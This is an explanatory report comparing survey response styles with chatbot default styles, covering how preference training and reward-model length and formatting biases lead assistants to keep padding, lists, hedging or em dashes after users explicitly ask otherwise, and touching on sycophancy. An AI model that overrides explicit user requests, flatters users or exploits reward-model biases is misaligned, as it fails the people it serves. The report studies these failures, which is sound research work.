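# Trained response styles that override what the user asked for

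## Response styles in surveys and default styles in chatbots

A user asks a chatbot to explain, in two plain sentences, how a heat pump warms a house. The chatbot replies with a bulleted list of five points and a closing caveat that results vary by climate and the user should consult a qualified installer. The physics may be correct, but the user asked for two sentences, and the chatbot would have given roughly the same answer if the user hadn't specified a format.

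A model's default style is the length, formatting, tone and hedging it uses when the user has said nothing about them. Sometimes part of that style stays in the answer after the user has asked for something else. Similarly, people who fill in questionnaires carry habits from one question to the next, such as agreeing with statements regardless of their content or ticking the middle box. Psychologists have spent some eighty years working out how to detect those habits and adjust for them. Their methods look useful for chatbots, but they developed them for rating scales and have tested them mostly on questionnaires, so applying them to requests about the form of an answer is still a proposal.

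### Habits of answering in people

A response style is a respondent's tendency to use the answer format in a certain way whatever the content of the question. *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint* (Zhang and Wang, 2020) lists four main ones: acquiescence, disacquiescence, extreme style and midpoint style. They are easiest to see on a pair of statements that point in opposite directions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives the example of "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Both measure neuroticism, but agreeing with the second indicates less of it, so questionnaire designers call it a reverse-keyed item.

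Suppose a person who worries slightly more than most answers both on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). With no response style at work, the answers would be 4 and 2. A strong habit would change them like this:

| Style | Tendency | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | to agree | 4 | 4 |
| Disacquiescence | to disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Extreme | to choose the ends of the scale | 5 | 1 |
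| Midpoint | to choose the middle | 3 | 3 |

The acquiescent respondent's habit is visible because the two statements they agreed with can hardly both be true. The extreme and midpoint answers contain no such contradiction, since a very anxious person could answer with a 5 and a 1, and an average person with two 3s. To detect these habits, a researcher has to look across many unrelated questions. Zhang and Wang used sixty nearly unrelated items from a German student survey (the average correlation between them, ignoring sign, was 0.06). On a seven-point scale, the 7,570 students chose one of the two ends 29% of the time on average, and the exact middle 16% of the time. A student who chooses the ends on most of sixty unrelated items probably does not feel that strongly about all of them.

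Response styles can produce false findings. *Response Styles in Survey Research*, a review by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas that lists eight styles, cites marketing data in which people's health consciousness correlated at 0.28 with their ethnocentrism, though there is no obvious reason why it should. The correlation fell to 0.02 when the researchers controlled for response styles.

Social desirability and careless responding also spoil questionnaire answers, and both are easy to confuse with response styles. Social desirability means answering so as to look good, which depends on content because a respondent has to read a statement to know which answer is flattering. Careless respondents barely read the statements. According to *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026), social desirability and carelessness change with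 the stakes of the test or the mental burden on the respondent, while midpoint and extreme styles are tied to the rating scale itself.

Response styles can be hard to distinguish from carelessness. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, point out that someone who ticks "4" all the way down a page may have a habit of agreeing or may have stopped reading. Reverse-keyed items help with detection but are not conclusive, so researchers also check how long a person spent on each page, or whether the person endorses a statement like "I eat rocks". In an online experiment that 743 people completed, Alarcon and Lee found only a modest relationship between carelessness and response styles. They suggest that the two differ in effort, since a person with a response style may at least glance at the item and register whether it sounds positive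 or negative.

### From response sets to response styles

The idea goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who was studying true-false exams in the early 1940s. Students who do not know an answer tend to put "true". This habit gives weaker students unearned marks on true statements, which narrows the gap between them and stronger students, but loses them marks on false statements, which widens it. The false items therefore measure knowledge better than the true ones, although the examiner meant both to serve the same purpose. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* recounts this work and adds that this tendency to agree, called acquiescence, operates mainly when the respondent lacks knowledge or certainty, a detail that matters for chatbots.

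In 1946 Cronbach named the general phenomenon "response set" and defined it as a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content came in a different form. One can therefore test for a response set by keeping the content fixed, changing the form and checking whether the answer changes. Cronbach regarded response sets mostly as a source of error that tests should be designed to eliminate.

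In *Content and Style in Personality Assessment*, a 1957 memorandum, Messick and Douglas Jackson presented evidence that people's characteristic reactions to the form of an item could yield reliable and possibly useful measures in their own right. A year later they proposed the name "response style" for the stable reactions, to distinguish them from the effects of a passing mood or a quirk of one test session. A 1964 memorandum by Messick, also titled *Response Sets*, defines response style as a consistent way of responding to some aspect of a test's form, apart from specific item content, that endures over time and appears to some degree outside tests. Other psychologists doubted that such enduring styles matter much, and a long dispute followed.

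Definitions have since narrowed. Messick counted the tendency to give desirable answers as a response set because it passes Cronbach's test: a forced choice between two equally desirable statements can make it disappear. Meiser and colleagues treat it as a separate concept. Anyone who applies the idea of response sets to chatbots has to decide which definition to use, since a chatbot's free-text answer has a form but no rating scale.

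### Default style, and when it overrides a request

A chatbot starts out as a model that continues text. Without further training, it might follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have people pick the better answer from each of many pairs. People cannot read every answer, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its scores to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including longer answers and bullet points if the reward model scores them higher.

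Developers intend some of the resulting style, and the rest is a side effect. None of it is a fault in itself, since an answer must have some length even when the user doesn't specify one.

A chatbot's default style can be a fault once the user makes a request. It counts as overriding the request only if the request was explicit, feasible and permitted, and each condition rules out a different kind of false alarm.

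"Keep it light" is not an explicit instruction. A user who writes it and gets three hundred words may be right to be annoyed, but nobody can say how many words would have been few enough.

The request "Name all fifty US states in twenty words" is explicit but impossible, because the names alone take more than fifty words. Other requests are possible in principle but beyond a particular model. If a model asked for exactly 137 words writes 131 on one try and 142 on the next, it is probably just bad at counting, because misses on both sides of the target give no sign of a pull toward any default.

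The permission condition concerns rules that take priority over the user's requests. Suppose a developer's rules require an emergency number in every answer about overdoses, and a user asks the chatbot to leave it out. The chatbot includes the number anyway because of the rule, and trained habit may have played no part.

The heat pump request passes. "Two" is as explicit as a request gets, and although "plain" leaves some room, it is hard to stretch it to cover five bullet points. Nothing about the subject calls for a forbidden answer. And the request is feasible: *A fluid that boils at a low temperature picks up heat from the outside air and turns to vapour. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hot enough to warm the house as it condenses indoors.*

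Here, "explicit request" means a request that meets all three conditions, and "style persistence" means the part of the default style that remains in the answer after such a request. Both terms describe the answer, whatever its cause. The model may have processed the instruction and still returned to its usual style, or the instruction may have had no effect because it was in the middle of a very long prompt. The second case is closer to careless responding than to a response style, but the two cannot be distinguished from a single answer.

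### Matching the kinds

Each survey response style has a rough counterpart in what chatbots write. These pairings are proposals, but researchers have given many questionnaires to language models, and the results support some pairings more than others.

Hedging in chatbots resembles midpoint style in surveys. For example, when a user asks which of two laptops to buy, the chatbot answers that both have strengths and the choice depends on the user's needs. Survey researchers have long been unsure what choosing the middle box means. According to Messick, the respondent may be evading, undecided or indifferent, or may simply read the label differently from other people. A chatbot's hedge is similarly ambiguous, since it may reflect habit or evidence that really is balanced.

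*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) offers some support for this pairing. The researchers had language models answer a 68-item Lithuanian workplace survey in place of 100 real employees, giving each model an employee's age, position, sector and a few other facts. Forty-seven models wrote their answers as text, and 14 returned a probability for each point on the scale. Every model used the midpoint at least as often as people did, and most used it clearly more often. This fits a hedging habit, but it also fits sensible guessing, since a forecaster who knows only a stranger's age and job will often do best by staying near the middle.

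Automatic agreement in chatbots corresponds to acquiescence in surveys. For example, a chatbot might endorse a claim when one user asserts it and endorse the opposite when another user does. Praising a bad poem is closer to social desirability bias, since the answer depends on what would please. Questionnaire studies of language models give surprisingly little support to the comparison with acquiescence. According to the literature review in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions in 2024 and found that the models generally did not show human-like response biases, including acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models nine tasks in English, German and Polish. Turning the questions into a yes/no format changed the answers significantly,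 but in English the models leaned toward "no".

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 post-trained models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agree more with "I worry about things" tend to agree less with "I keep my cool", but models that gave high ratings to one kind of statement tended to give high ratings to its opposite too. They estimate that this directional bias, toward agreeing or disagreeing whatever the statement, accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, against 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Some models lean toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing, and Meyer and colleagues argue that sycophancy, the trained tendency to please the user, would have pushed them all in the same direction. They doubt that post-training readily explains the bias, but they could not check this directly because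 they tested no models from before post-training.

Some apparent agreement also comes from misreading the statement. On "I usually resist new ideas", employees in the Lithuanian survey averaged 1.86 out of 5, while one model, Microsoft-Decision-1, averaged 3.86. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that this model answered most negated statements as if they were positive. The median text-writing model in their study agreed more than people did, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

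Models may still agree automatically with users in conversation. A user who says "I think the contract is valid" has expressed an opinion that the model can agree with, whereas a questionnaire item is nobody's opinion. The two situations may trigger different habits. If so, a model's acquiescence score on a questionnaire is a poor guide to how it will treat a user's claims.

The pairing of overconfident wording with extreme style is the weakest. Messick mentions self-confidence in expressing opinions and a desire for certainty as possible reasons why people mark the ends of a scale, but models that answer questionnaires mostly avoid the ends. In the Lithuanian data, people gave extreme answers 27% of the time, while gpt-5.4-mini, a widely used model, did so 2.4% of the time. None of the fourteen models that returned probabilities went above 19.6%. A chatbot can still write "this is definitely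 the cause" when it should not. But certainty of wording is different from extremity of opinion, since a person can be quite certain that the right answer is 3.

The same chatbot can both hedge and be overconfident. Among the German students, those who chose the ends of the scale more often tended to choose the middle less often, but the correlation was a moderate −0.40, so the two habits are not simply opposites. Similarly, a chatbot might well hedge about medicine and overclaim about history. If it did so reliably, the pattern would depend on the subject and so would not be a response style in the strict sense.

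Verbosity and formatting have no counterpart among the four main survey response styles, because tick-box answers cannot vary in length. They do fit the general idea of using the answer format in a certain way regardless of content. An older and closer precedent is a response set that Messick calls inclusiveness, which is very nearly a default length. When the instructions set no limit, as in "list the activities that interest you", some people consistently give many answers and others few.

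Inclusiveness is not an override, however, because it appears only where nobody has set a limit for the answer to break. The best precedent for a habit that survives instructions is guessing on examinations. When examiners threaten heavy penalties for wrong answers, students guess less on average, but bold students still guess more than cautious ones. The instruction changes everyone's behavior but leaves some of the differences between people in place. One would expect the same if chatbots with different defaults were all asked to be brief.

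### Where the comparison is loose

Surveys use people's answers to estimate traits that can't be observed directly, such as neuroticism, and a response style distorts those answers. A chatbot's response can be compared directly with the user's request, which makes errors easier to measure. If the user asked for 50 words and got 120, the error is 70 words, and no statistical model is needed to find it. Requests about tone are harder to check because somebody has to judge whether an answer is "friendly". The 120-word answer is wrong only because the user asked for 50. When the user doesn't request a length, there is no neutral length from which to measure a bias.

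Applying the term to chatbots also relies on Messick's older, broader definition of response style as consistency in the manner of response, which covers prose well enough. Meiser and colleagues tie midpoint and extreme styles closely to rating scales, which a chatbot answering in prose doesn't use. Later statistical methods assume a fixed set of answer categories, so researchers applying them to chatbots must first convert free text into counts of features such as words, bullet points or hedging phrases.

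Response styles in people and chatbots also have different origins. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas trace people's response styles to education, age, personality and culture, and to circumstances such as whether the survey is conducted by telephone or on paper. A chatbot's default style comes from training that its developers ran and can run again. We can therefore infer little about which models will acquiesce from findings about which people do. The doubts that Meyer and colleagues raise about post-training apply here too: a model's bias on a personality inventory and its tendency to use bullet points could have separate origins, even if the same arithmetic describes both.

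A model can also answer the same question thousands of times. People cannot usefully do this because they remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, a problem that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas note for methods that rely on repeated measurement. A model has no earlier answer to be consistent with if each request starts a fresh conversation and any memory feature is switched off. Collecting the answers is also cheap. The fourteen models that returned probabilities in the Lithuanian study produced 95,200 answers for a total of $1.27.

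However, asking one model repeatedly is not the same as surveying many respondents. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent the same twenty profiles to those models again, between 89 and 100% of the rounded answers were identical, depending on the model. The text-writing models varied from one run to the next, but far less than people vary from each other. With a thousand answers from one chatbot, a researcher can measure that chatbot's habit very precisely. Drawing conclusions about chatbots in general requires many different models, and there are far fewer models than people to survey.

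## How preference training produces a default style

When people comparing answers slightly prefer long or formatted ones, training the assistant on the reward model's scores can turn that preference into a strong habit.

### From choices to scores

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers usually fit these numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

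P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The S-shaped curve on the right is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

If a reward model has learned to add 0.2 to an answer's score for every 100 extra words, a padded answer that is 300 words longer than a plain one, and no better, will score 0.6 higher. The padded answer should then win about 65% of comparisons between the two.

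A reward model can learn to favor longer answers even if no rater cares about length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, explains that a longer answer is more likely to contain whatever the rater wanted. The training data record which answer won but not why, and length is much easier to detect than a good explanation.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely reward models' scores track answer length. It used three preference datasets, based on human ratings, Stack Exchange upvotes and automatic labels, in which the longer answer was preferred in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. Yet when the resulting reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length correlated at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The models had learned very little from most training pairs. The few pairs they predicted confidently were mostly ones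 where the longer answer was preferred, and most of their confident errors were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

### From scores to habits

If developers trained the assistant for reward alone, it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The assistant maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. The coefficient β sets how much that movement costs. This objective has an exact solution, which is easiest to read as odds:

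new odds of a over b = old odds × e^((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the plain one by e^3, or about 20, because the padded answer has an advantage of 0.6. If the starting model wrote the plain answer four times out of five and the padded one otherwise, the trained model would write the padded one five times out of six.

Most of that amplification comes from dividing by β. At a coefficient of 1, training would multiply the odds of the padded answer by 65/35, which are also its odds of winning a comparison. Smaller coefficients amplify the preference, and researchers often use them. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04, at which even a 56% preference for one of two answers would multiply its odds by about 400. Real training runs usually stop well short of this end point, and many developers rescale the rewards first, so the formula shows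 the direction and rough strength of the pressure but doesn't predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

When Singhal and colleagues trained assistants on three datasets, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) on the first, from 203 to 257 on the second, and from 59 to 94 on the third. On the first dataset, reward hardly rose among answers of similar length, and 98% of the gain came from the shift to longer answers. But on the Stack Exchange questions, about half of the gain was unrelated to length.

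They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer's length was to a target, which they set above the starting model's average. On the first dataset, language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting assistant's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the assistant trained with the real reward model.

### Why a request may not be enough

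One reward model scores the answers to every prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that Bradley-Terry training depends only on differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. A bonus for length doesn't cancel, because the answers differ in length. A reward model that learned this bonus from thousands of ordinary questions will also apply it to a question that ends "in under 50 words", unless training taught it an exception.

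A reward model could learn an exception for users who ask for brevity, since reward models do use the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation between the models' average scores and people's average ratings across prompts fell from 0.40–0.58 to roughly zero. Treating the length bonus as the same size on every prompt is therefore a simplification. But to learn the exception, a reward model needs pairs in which the user asked for brevity and the rater chose the brief answer. If such pairs are rare, the bonus will apply at close to full strength even when the user asks for a brief answer.

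The reward for obeying the request and the bonus for length are combined into one score, so one can outweigh the other. In the table below, the user has asked for a short answer. The padded answer still earns its 0.6, and the short answer earns some reward for obeying. The coefficient is again 0.2.

| Reward for obeying | Padded answer wins | Odds of the padded answer after training |
|---|---|---|
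| 0 | 65% | 20 times higher |
| 0.3 | 57% | 4.5 times higher |
| 0.6 | 50% | unchanged |
| 1.0 | 40% | 7 times lower |

When the bonus exceeds the reward for obeying, training makes the assistant more likely to ignore the request, which produces an override. In the last row, a reward of 1.0 for obeying makes the padded answer only 7 times less likely, compared with about 150 times without the length bonus. The assistant usually learns to comply in that case, but some of the default style can persist.

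Direct evidence for this last link is scarce. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide the best in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with various reward models and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The model scored 72.8% before this training. Training with a standard reward model lowered the score to 70.1%, while training with one debiased for length raised it to 78.0%. A weaker starting model scored 44.9% before training, 45.1% after training with the standard reward model and 52.3% with the debiased one.

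They also tried subtracting a little reward for every token, and Llama's score dropped to 65.5%. This makes sense if rewarding brevity regardless of the request interferes with following instructions, just as rewarding length does. However, IFEval tests many kinds of instructions, so the overall scores don't show how much of the change came from requests about length.

### Reward models and people on controlled pairs

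Long answers differ from short ones in many ways, so a correlation between length and reward can't show that length itself earns the reward. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They studied five:

- length, meaning extra words that add little
- structure, such as numbered or bulleted lists
- jargon that the question doesn't call for
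- sycophancy
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write an answer to each. They told it to rewrite the answer to exaggerate the feature, then to rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting changes a text in small unintended ways and this way both texts contain such changes. Four open reward models scored each pair. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided.

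The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, but people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people chose it, though the judges here were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people also strongly preferred it. They scored the flattering version higher somewhat less often than people chose it.

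Over all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Flipping a coin would give 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data shared by all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. This preference for jargon is slight, yet on the controlled pairs the reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did. The average correlation across the five features was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

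They addressed this by adding training data. They found pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o insert it into the rejected answer, and kept the original label. This trains the reward model on examples where adding a feature such as jargon to the worse answer doesn't make it the better one. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

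The change varied widely between features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. The researchers attribute the rises to overcorrection. This is plausible because the feature is always in the rejected response in the new pairs, so training on them teaches the reward model to penalize it even where people like it. With about 100 test pairs per feature, the smaller changes are uncertain. The 95% interval for length runs from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0.

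These results concern reward models only. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train an assistant with the repaired models, and they did not use their pairs to test what happens when a user asks for a particular style.

### A few hundred wrong labels

Very little data is enough to make a reward model favor formatting. Li and colleagues added pairs of identical text to a set of 71,600 preference pairs, labeling the version with bold type or a list "preferred". About 500 of the added pairs used bold (0.7% of the data) and about 1,000 used lists (1.4%). On test pairs that differed only in formatting, a standard reward model scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. A model with no formatting bias would be near 50%.

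*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the design and, it seems, of those two figures, which match the paper's to the decimal. Zhang and colleagues did not first remove the answers that already contained bold type or lists, so the mislabelled pairs may not fully explain the figures.

Their cleaner version removed those answers before adding any mislabelled pairs. The reward model then scored bold higher 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0%. Adding both kinds of mislabelled pair raised these figures to 83.0% and 80.0%. Adding only bold pairs, at 0.7% of the data, raised the figure for bold to 88.0%. Even list pairs amounting to 0.14% of the data raised the figure for lists to 71.5%. The near-90% win rates therefore somewhat overstate the effect of the wrong labels alone, but the conclusion still holds.

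A likely reason is that the two answers in a mislabelled pair differ only in formatting, so nothing else can explain the label. Ordinary pairs differ in dozens of ways and contain little information about formatting, so a few hundred clear examples can outweigh tens of thousands of ambiguous ones. Real datasets probably contain few pairs this clean, so although the experiment shows how sensitive reward models are, it doesn't show how their biases usually arise.

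Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the bias carries over to assistants. Training with the biased reward models increased the share of answers with bold type and lists. The increase was larger when the reward model scored new answers that the assistant wrote during training than when the assistant learned from a single batch collected beforehand. Surprisingly, the reward model trained on the cleaned data also increased both kinds of formatting, although it scored lists almost neutrally. Answers with lists may also tend to have content that scores well, so rewarding that content would also increase the use of lists.

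To remove the bias, Li and colleagues attached a small classifier to the reward model to predict, from the model's internal activity, which of the two answers had the formatting. They trained the reward model to predict people's choices while making that prediction as hard as possible for the classifier. This reduced the win rates to 51.2% for bold and 52.0% for lists.

Zhang and colleagues had already achieved about the same neutrality by deleting every pair with formatted answers, but this removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at its main task. Li and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than the standard reward model on RewardBench's difficult chat questions (80.1% against 71.4%), on safety and on reasoning, but less accurate on easy chat questions (93.0% against 98.3%). Some of the improvement may come from the base model, however, because their method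 started from Llama 3.1 and the figures they compare it with appear to come from reward models that Zhang and colleagues built on the older Llama 3.

### Other places a style could come from

A default style can also come from sources other than a biased reward model, and the odds formula helps sort them. The old odds reflect whatever the model learned before preference training, from pretraining text and supervised examples of good answers. The reward term reflects the raters' real tastes and any information that longer answers carry, as well as the reward model's mistakes.

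A model may write lists, caveats and long explanations because the web text it was pretrained on is full of them. Researchers can test this directly by comparing a model before and after post-training, as they have done with dashes. Pretraining can't fully explain length, because the assistants that Singhal and colleagues studied grew wordier after pretraining.

Changing only the reward also changes the length of the answers. *RRM* (2024) balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the reward model's training data, and the assistants trained with that reward model wrote shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues balanced lengths in a similar way on the Stack Exchange data, and the average answer fell to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203. The reward is therefore a cause of length in these experiments, and it can make answers longer or shorter.

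**Supervised examples.** An assistant that learns from long, formatted examples will begin preference training with those habits. Zhang and colleagues found that Meta's released version of Llama 3 already used a lot of bold type and lists before they trained it further, while another version with only supervised training used them much less. This comparison can't show whether the supervised examples caused the difference, because different teams made the two versions with different examples, and Meta's had also been through preference training.

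Reward models can also favor the style of particular language models, which makes it harder to separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised examples. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that all of their scores depended partly on how typical an answer's wording was of certain language models. The average correlation was weak, around 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. If developers use chatbot-written answers both as supervised examples and in preference pairs, the same style can enter at both stages.

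Some of the default style may be what people want. The controlled pairs suggest that people want lists but not padding. People favored lists about as strongly as the reward models did. Voters in public chatbot comparisons also lean toward bold text. However, a general preference for lists doesn't justify using one after the user has written "no lists", because most raters were judging answers to people who had made no such request.

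A longer answer often explains more. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers in its data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not distinguish them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but acknowledges that people often favor detailed answers and that some correlation with length may be legitimate.

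Singhal and colleagues trained an assistant only to reach a target length. On their first dataset, its answers won 56% of comparisons and averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave no advantage, winning 48% with an average of 141 tokens, so the trained assistant's gain did not come from length alone. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, which made descriptive detail the easier way to reach the target length. If so, a reward for length can produce some real information along with the padding. However, the judges were language models and may have had a length bias of their own.

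The evidence on length is also getting old. When Fein and colleagues gave reward models correct but wordy solutions to school math problems, an older model scored them higher for the extra words, but several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes below concise wrong answers. The developers of the newer models had chosen their training data to remove the length bias and seem to have overcorrected. On a set of general prompts, the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for the 2023 reward models, which were tested on other prompts. If commercial reward models have changed in the same way, which outsiders can't check, the wordiness of current chatbots needs some other explanation, such as supervised examples or a deliberate choice by developers.

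Results from Li and colleagues complicate this account. Their standard reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores (a correlation of 0.53), even though the preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). They conclude that this kind of training is itself prone to learning that longer is better. But they appear to have calculated the correlation over all prompts together, so some of it could come from prompts that call for long answers and also happen to receive high scores. Such differences between prompts cancel out when a reward model compares two answers to the same question.

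The reward explanation fits hedging worst. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. A chatbot trained on such scores should hedge less. But vague answers earned extra reward in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs. Preference training may therefore discourage open admissions of doubt while encouraging vague statements, and a user who wants a direct answer would be unhappy with either. Caveats about medical or legal risk may instead come from developers' rules or from the examples written to illustrate them.

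Most of the experiments in which researchers trained assistants used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much the biases they found carry over to assistants. A better test would train several assistants from one base model, varying the supervised examples and the reward independently. For example, some might learn from short examples and a reward that favors length, and others from long examples and a reward that is neutral about length. Researchers could then measure each assistant's default response length and how much of it remains when users ask for 50 words.

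## Length, formatting and punctuation when the user asks otherwise

Many published figures on wordy chatbots come from tests in which nobody asked for brevity, so they describe default styles. To find out whether a default overrides a request, researchers have to make the request and see how much of the default remains.

### When the user requests nothing

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, then counted how many characters each model wrote beyond that length. "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" needs only "Jupiter". GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, gave exactly that answer, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro added bullet points about the planet's mass, its diameter and the number of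 Earths that would fit inside.

The prompts are 126 factual questions with one short answer, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 nearly empty messages, such as "help" or a row of dots, to which the best reply is a brief request for clarification. Borisov and colleagues scored each model by taking its median excess in each group and averaging the three medians. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score of the 76 models, at 23 characters. The much newer GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87. Newer models were slightly wordier overall, with a correlation of 0.21 between score and release date.

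The same model can be terse on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. Grok 4 Fast added a median of 1.5 characters to a line of code and 153.5 to a factual answer. GPT-5.2 added 21 characters to code but 190 to its replies to nearly empty messages. Because of this variation, measuring how much of a model's default length remains when a user asks for something different requires measuring the default on the same prompts.

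Models also write too much on longer tasks. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen models' answers to 413 legal research questions with answers by practicing attorneys, which averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words and GPT-5.5 about 990. Only GPT-5.4-mini, at about 350, wrote less than the attorneys. After reading answers to a few sample questions, the researchers attributed most of the extra length to section headers, background, and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points.

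However, the wordier models tended to get more of the legal questions completely right (a rank correlation of about 0.7). Drozdov and colleagues think this reflects general ability, since GPT-5.5 had the second-best accuracy with some of the shortest answers.

YapBench and the legal benchmark both measure defaults. Nobody asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a 500-word memo, so its 2,320 words broke no instruction.

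A plain request for brevity can remove much of the excess text. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, labeled the parts of 500 answers from ten older models and found that the core answer made up about 42% of the text. When they told models to give only the minimal answer, length fell by as much as 88%, and the short answers matched the reference answers better than the long ones did.

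### Formatting and dashes

Current models usually obey a single request about format. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, twenty prompts with and without a request for a particular format. Every model used the format at least 18 times when asked and at most five times when not asked. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on constraints covering format, wording, tone and language. When no other instruction conflicted with the constraint, every model obeyed it at least 94% of the time.

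Punctuation habits are less conspicuous than lists or headings, and harder to suppress in some models. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) studied the em dash, the long dash that many readers now take as a sign of AI writing. Twelve models from five companies wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, both with no further instruction and with an instruction to write flowing prose without headers, bullet points, bold text, lists or any other Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for formatting. Most models wrote ten essays under each condition, for a total of about 240,000 words.

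The instruction reduced headings, lists and bold text to zero in eleven models and to 0.9 per 1,000 words in the twelfth, Claude Haiku 3.5. Its effect on dashes varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.09 dashes per 1,000 words to 0.19, but GPT-4.1 only went from 10.62 to 9.10. Meta's two Llama models used no dashes with or without the instruction.

The prose-only instruction did not mention dashes, so GPT-4.1 did not violate it by using them. Freeburg therefore ran another experiment on four of the models, adding the sentence "Do not use em dashes." The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words, and the last column is the rate under the ban divided by the rate with no instruction.

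| Model | No instruction | Prose only | Prose only, dashes banned | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% |

A ban on dashes is explicit and easy to obey, yet GPT-4.1 still used about four per 1,000 words when given one. That is more than the average of 3.23 that Freeburg found in eight published essays by people who were under no ban, although individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

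The two zeros are not equally impressive. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up a strong habit, whereas GPT-5.4 used hardly any dashes to begin with.

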